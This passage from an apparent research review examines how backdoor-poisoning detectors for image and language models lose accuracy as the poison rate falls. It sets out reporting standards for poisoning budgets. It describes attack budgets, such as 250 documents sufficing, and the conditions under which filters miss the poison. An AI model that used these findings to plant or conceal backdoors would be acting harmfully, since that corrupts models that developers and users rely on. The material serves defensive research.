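The method deletes images even when there is no poison, because the guess determines how many it deletes. In Qi and colleagues' tests it removed 15% of an unpoisoned CIFAR-10, which is what a guess of 500 poisoned images per class would produce. On poisoned data, its false-positive rates of 4.2% to 4.5% in many of the tests fit a guess of 150, which is probably the true number of poisoned images and which a real defender would not know. If the defender guesses 250 and the attacker has planted 1,000, at least 625 poisoned images remain.

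The guarantee behind Spectral Signatures also weakens as the poison rate falls. If poison makes up a share ε of a class, and the data's standard deviation in any direction is at most σ, the method provably separates the two groups when their averages are at least

σ × √(6/ε)

apart. For ε = 5% this is about 11 standard deviations. If the 260 million documents formed a single class with 250 poisoned members, it would be about 2,500. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, and Tran and colleagues made no effort to optimise the constant, so the method may work with less separation. But the guarantee becomes much harder to satisfy.

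Li and colleagues designed *TraceGuard* so that defenders don't have to guess how much data to delete. It ranks the examples by several measures, such as whether similar-looking pictures have similar captions and whether the same phrase recurs across unrelated pictures. It then looks for a group near the top of several rankings and sets the amount to delete based on how clearly that group stands out. Averaged over 19 attacks, it removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In one comparison, five attacks still succeeded 59% to 100% of the time when the filter deleted a fixed 5% of the data, but at most 3.2% of the time when it set the amount itself.

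*TraceGuard* still failed when poison was rare. In a test that varied the rate for one attack, it missed the poison at all four non-zero rates below 5%. Deciding how much to delete helps only if the poisoned examples rank near the top. The filter also deleted 5% to 10% of poison-free datasets drawn from a single source and 20% of a mixed one. Deleting 5% of a web corpus of 260 million documents would remove 13 million.

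### Detection as the rate falls

Several other papers report weaker detection at lower poison rates. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* found three established detectors, including Spectral Signatures, "quite sensitive to the poisoning rate". Most of the attacks still succeeded at least 90% of the time at 1%, the lowest rate it tested, so the tests didn't reach rates low enough to make most of them fail. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) attributes its own "unusually" low detection rates to its low poison rate, and notes that the original papers on the competing methods used much higher ones. When it raised the rate to 10%, an older detector identified 66% to 98% of the poisoned models, depending on the attack.

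*PiDAn* (2022) presents a detector that works reliably when more than 10% of the samples are poisoned. At 5%, its anomaly score was about 2, below the alarm threshold of 3. The paper argues that attackers gain little by poisoning only 5%, because their success rates fell to 65% on one image dataset and 80% on another. This is a fair defence of the detector on those two datasets, but it does not carry over to a larger one, where an attacker could have the same number of poisoned images at a much lower rate.

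Qi and colleagues' Confusion Training has the best results here at low poison rates. The defender needs a small set of trusted images, 2,000 in the main tests, and trains a detecting model on them alongside the suspect data. At every training step, the defender gives the trusted images new random wrong labels and much more weight than the suspect data. The wrong labels stop the model from learning what a cat or a truck normally looks like, without interfering with the link between a trigger and the attacker's label. The defender therefore suspects that an image is poisoned if the model still predicts its given label.

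Confusion Training detected nearly all the poison in most tests at rates from 0.1% to 10%, with a slight drop at 0.1% against two attacks designed to evade detection. On CIFAR-10, 0.1% is 50 images, fewer than many attacks need, so this is a demanding test if attack success depends on the number of poisoned samples. But 0.1% is about a thousand times the poison rate of 250 documents in 260 million. The method also removed 2.2% of the images from an unpoisoned CIFAR-10, and nobody has shown that it works on the pretraining data of a language model.

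Rare poison is sometimes easier to detect, though. Some detectors flag an example when its nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation are unusually far away. If there is a lot of poison, a poisoned example's nearest neighbours are other poisoned examples close to it, so it isn't flagged. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), one such detector scored an AUC of 0.0 at a poison rate of 10%, meaning that it ranked every poisoned example as less suspicious than every clean one. At lower rates it tended to rank poisoned examples as more suspicious. Related detectors worked at 10% if they compared each example with more neighbours.

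*Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) also found slightly stronger protection at low poison rates. After Spectral Signatures cleaned CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 18.7% of the time with 50 poisoned images and 24.2% with 500. The extra images probably helped less than expected because the attacker had already used the ones that were hardest to detect.

A high rate does not guarantee detection either. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports tests in which 100 of 800 images were poisoned and Spectral Signatures was told which class to search. It flagged 135 images per test, and in most tests none of them was poisoned. The filters in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mostly caught nothing, because the poisoned examples looked like ordinary, relevant questions and answers. The best filter had an F1 score of 0.378 out of 1, which combines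 the share of poisoned examples it caught with the share of flagged examples that were poisoned.

A developer can also test the finished model for a backdoor, which avoids searching millions of documents. *HalluProbe* (2026) takes this approach with models that process images and text. Its accuracy on poisoned models rose quickly at low poison rates and then stayed level, and the attack success rate levelled off over the same range. This suggests that the detector responds to the backdoor itself rather than to the amount of poison. However, the test included only poisoned models, so it did not measure false alarms.

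Souly and colleagues call for defences that work at scale against a constant number of poisoned samples. Testing a data filter this way takes fairly little compute, since researchers can keep the same 250 poisoned examples and add clean data. *TraceGuard*, for example, scores examples without training the model it protects, and the compute it used grew roughly in proportion to the data up to about 600,000 examples. At that size, 250 poisoned examples would be a poison rate of 0.04%.

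### Where the rate is the better unit

The number of poisoned samples describes what an attack needs, but a rate can better describe how many samples an attacker can supply. Suppose 2% of the people writing a company's fine-tuning data are hostile and everyone writes the same number of examples. The attackers then supply 20 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 2,000 in a dataset of 100,000. The German backdoor in GPT-3.5 needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples, so these attackers would fail on the small dataset but succeed on any with more than about 4,500 examples.

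The rate also determines how visible an attack is. If a reviewer reads 1,000 randomly chosen documents from a corpus with poison rate r, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − r)^1,000.

If 1% of a corpus is poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a more than 99.99% chance of including at least one poisoned document. If 250 documents among 260 million are poisoned, the chance is about 0.1%. When an attacker needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, a sample of the same size is less likely to include one as the corpus grows.

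A rate is also the better unit when the attack plants a false claim about a well-known subject, as long as the rate is the poisoned share of the text on that subject.

On one fixed dataset, either the poison rate or the number of poisoned samples works. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* reports both as "0.1%(50)", which takes almost no space. The rate needs a clear denominator. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* switches to the share of the target class for attacks that leave labels correct, so its 50% rate for those attacks would be 5% of a dataset with ten equal classes.

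*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* uses high poison rates to test whether defences work against a malicious developer. In that setting the rate describes the data mixture the attacker chose, so it would make little sense to look for the smallest number of poisoned samples that works.

### What to report

Readers can compare poisoning budgets only if papers give enough detail to convert them. A complete statement would include:

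- the number of distinct poisoned samples, and what counts as a sample
- the average number of tokens in a sample, and how many of them the attacker changed
- the size of the training set in both samples and tokens
- the number of passes through the data
- where the poison falls in training, and the poison density of the batches that contain it
- the batch size, learning rate and learning-rate schedule
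- the size of the model, and whether training started from scratch
- the definition of success, the number of random seeds and the largest budget that failed
- any training after the poison, and the attack success rate at the end of it.

The largest budget at which the attack failed is easy to leave out, but without it, readers can't tell from "250 documents were enough" whether 20 would have been enough too.

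Zhang and colleagues' budget is a good example of a rate to rewrite. Souly and colleagues summarise it as access to 0.1% of the pretraining data. A fuller version would be:

The poison made up 100 million of the 100 billion training tokens (0.1%), in at least 330,000 chat-style documents of under 300 tokens each. If the clean documents had Dolma's average length, at least 0.23% of all documents were poisoned. All five model sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, were trained on the same corpus, with the poison at random positions. After clean fine-tuning, the gibberish attack also worked at 0.01% and 0.001% of tokens, but not clearly at 0.0001%. A response counted as gibberish if a judge model gave it a perplexity above 100.

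The document counts are estimates from the length of the poisoned replies. A complete statement would replace them with exact numbers and add the learning rate, batch size and number of seeds. Even so, the longer version shows that 0.1% was far more than the gibberish attack needed.

The count-only budget is the "250 documents" of the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues:

> The poison was 250 distinct documents averaging 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in total, placed at random positions in a corpus that each model trained on once. It made up 0.007% of tokens in the smallest corpus (6 billion tokens) and 0.00016% in the largest (260 billion tokens), or about 0.0001% of documents in the largest if clean ones average 1,000 tokens. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained from scratch, the larger ones on more data, then tested without further training. In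 three runs per setting, the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size.

This statement also needs the learning rate and batch size.

Neither statement shows how the budget would change if the same model were trained on more clean data. To find out, researchers should vary the poison count and the amount of clean data separately. A useful minimum would be three poison counts, one too small to work, each combined with three amounts of clean data spanning a factor of at least 100, with several seeds per combination. The clean data should include examples that resemble the poison but lack the trigger, since a backdoor can depend on them. To test a defence, researchers could run the filter on the same combinations, train on the remaining data, and report both the number of surviving poisoned samples and the attack success rate.
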